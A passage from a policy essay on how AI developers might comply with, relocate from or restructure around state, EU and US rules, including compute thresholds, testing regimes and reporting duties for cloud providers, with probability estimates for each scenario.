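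| One American state requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents | Compliance, along with lobbying for a weaker federal law | 95% that no leading developer moves its headquarters or withdraws its main models because of the law | A leading developer does either, and its records or public filings show that the law was the main reason |
| The EU requires safety tests before a developer can sell a model there | Compliance for the main models, with some releases withheld for a time | 85% that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep selling their main models there | One of them withdraws its main models for more than six months |
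| The US limits the compute used in any training run on American soil | Reclassification, then offshore training | 70% that a leading developer trains a model above the limit abroad | No such run takes place, although developers could get enough chips abroad |
| The US applies the same limit to American companies everywhere and enforces it with export controls | Reclassification, then gains by rivals | 60% that a foreign developer has the most capable model within three years | American models still lead the main independent rankings after three years |

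**A disclosure duty in one state.** This is the easiest case, because complying costs little and a developer that withdrew from the state would lose all its customers there. Moving only its headquarters wouldn't free it from a law that also covers models used in the state, as New York's does. The remaining 5% is mainly the chance that a founder leaves over a wider dispute with the state and gives this law as the main reason.

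Developers are more likely to escape a rule through reclassification than by leaving the jurisdiction, but reclassification is harder to detect. A developer could write a vague framework, or release a distilled model that falls below the rule's threshold.

A safety framework published in California is available to readers everywhere, so this kind of rule spreads information at no extra cost. Whether California could change the models themselves outside the state is harder to say. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bradford's five conditions to three possible state rules and estimates the chance that companies would follow each one outside California:

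- **Rules on training data, about 80%.** Developers can't tell which of their training documents contain Californians' personal data, and training a second model without it would be very expensive.
- **Rules triggered by training compute, about 20%.** Josephson doubted that California had the political will. A developer could also save a copy of the model before training crossed the threshold, sell that copy in California and sell the finished model elsewhere.
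- **Rules like the EU's AI Act, about 80%.** European and Californian rules would reinforce each other.

California has since passed a law with a compute threshold, so the doubt about political will proved wrong. A large developer could not avoid that law by selling an unfinished copy, because once it has trained one model above the threshold, it must have a safety framework whatever else it sells. The last estimate looks high, because developers could comply with many of the AI Act's duties only in Europe, especially those that concern particular uses, as many services did with new rights under the GDPR.

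**A market-access rule in the EU.** In Bradford's theory, a strict rule is more likely to spread worldwide when a company can't sell different versions of its product in different markets. But that same constraint can also lead a company to leave the strict market. Suppose a developer earns €3 billion of profit a year in the EU and €12 billion elsewhere. A test that costs €200 million is worth passing. But suppose the EU requires a change in training that makes the model less useful everywhere and cuts profit outside the EU by €4 billion. If the developer had to choose between selling one model worldwide and giving up EU sales, it would leave, because complying would lose it more than the €3 billion it earns there.

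In practice, the developer has a third option, which is to keep selling Europeans an older or separate model. If that costs €1 billion in lost sales and extra work, it is better than either of the other two. This is why the table predicts that developers will withhold releases rather than withdraw. Strict rules on training are likely to spread worldwide when complying costs little, as is probably true of testing for dangerous abilities, and to lead to separate European versions when it costs a lot.

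The record fits this so far, since the companies in GovAI's study delayed or withheld some releases in the EU, but none left the market. There is perhaps a 65% chance that at least one major model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will reach the EU three months or more after the United States, mainly because of regulation. This prediction would be wrong if a repeat of GovAI's count found no such delay.

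The EU has less power over these companies than the United States does. If the EU supplied half of Anthropic's foreign revenue, it would account for only about a sixth of the company's total revenue. It is therefore much less certain that these companies would comply if the EU adopted a rule as expensive as a limit on training.

If the United States alone set a binding limit on training, developers would probably start by restructuring their work so that less of it fell under the limit. They could make more use of distillation or let models work longer on each question, and a limit on a single training run would not necessarily cover either. The closest precedent is the bank conduits, which grew quickly once regulators had settled on a low capital charge for one kind of guarantee. Moving training offshore would take longer because it requires a large data centre as well as engineers and lawyers.

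If the limit applied only within the United States, some developers would train abroad. An American developer could train a model in the Gulf, as Chinese companies did with rented chips in Malaysia, and sell it in New York. The main obstacle is that the US government, which would set the limit, also controls export licences for the chips. The 70% estimate depends on the government being slow to use that power, as it was with rented chips.

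A limit that applied to American companies wherever they operate would close this route. Redwood Research's argument is strongest here, because the president would already have decided to enforce the limit, and there is perhaps a 10% chance that any leading developer would move its headquarters abroad within two years. Leakage would instead come through foreign rivals. The limit would also become more restrictive each year, since foreign developers could keep increasing their compute while American ones couldn't.

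The 60% estimate is the least certain in the table. American developers could still improve their methods below the limit, and rivals would still be short of chips. If China adopted the same limit, the estimate would have to be much lower.

### Inspections, top-ups and duties on compute providers

Governments have reduced arbitrage in other industries without waiting for every country to agree. The AI equivalent of port inspection is testing every model sold in a market, wherever its developer trained it. The European Commission's power to evaluate models is already similar. Like port inspection, it has little effect on those who stay away. A developer that uses a model only inside its own company never brings it to market, and one that publishes its model's weights may have no European sales to lose.

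Safety tests could also work like a top-up tax, with other countries requiring whatever tests a lax country leaves out. Suppose a full set of tests costs $50 million and the country where a developer trains its model requires only $10 million worth. Other countries could refuse to let the model in until the developer had paid for the remaining $40 million worth. The developer would then save nothing by training in the lax country, and that country would have less reason to stay lax.

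The comparison with tax is limited because timing matters more for AI. A government that collects a tax late still gets the money, but a test after training can't undo an earlier theft of the weights or accident in the laboratory. The United States could also threaten retaliation to get its AI developers exempted, as it did over the minimum tax.

Duties on compute providers would apply earlier, during training. Providers would have to check who their customers are, report very large training runs and refuse those that lack a required licence. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do something like the first two for foreign customers. Like FATCA, such a rule would work through intermediaries the government can easily reach.

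A cloud provider could notice a frontier training run from how many chips a customer rents and for how long, without reading the customer's code. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Few customers rent that many chips for a month, but the provider would still have to ask those who do whether they are training a model or serving users.

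A customer might try to avoid detection by splitting a training run among several providers. If four providers each handled 3 × 10²⁵ operations, together they could exceed the threshold without any one of them reaching it. Regulators could catch this if all providers reported large customers to the same office at a lower threshold. Splitting a run between distant data centres is also slower and harder than running it in one place.

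Cloud companies aren't neutral, however. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, own shares in it, handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and compete with it, according to Reuters. Anthropic can't do without them, which makes them effective enforcers but also gives them a chance to learn about a competitor's plans. It would be safer to send the reports to a regulator that kept them confidential. Google also trains its models in its own data centres, so the duty would have to cover companies that use their own chips as well as those that rent them out.

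Of these remedies, duties on compute providers best suit a limit on training, because they can reach a developer that never sells the model. They would work abroad only while foreign data centres depended on American chips or American-controlled suppliers, which would let Washington make reporting a condition of the export licence. A data centre in Malaysia full of Chinese chips would need no such licence, and only Malaysia or China could require it to report.
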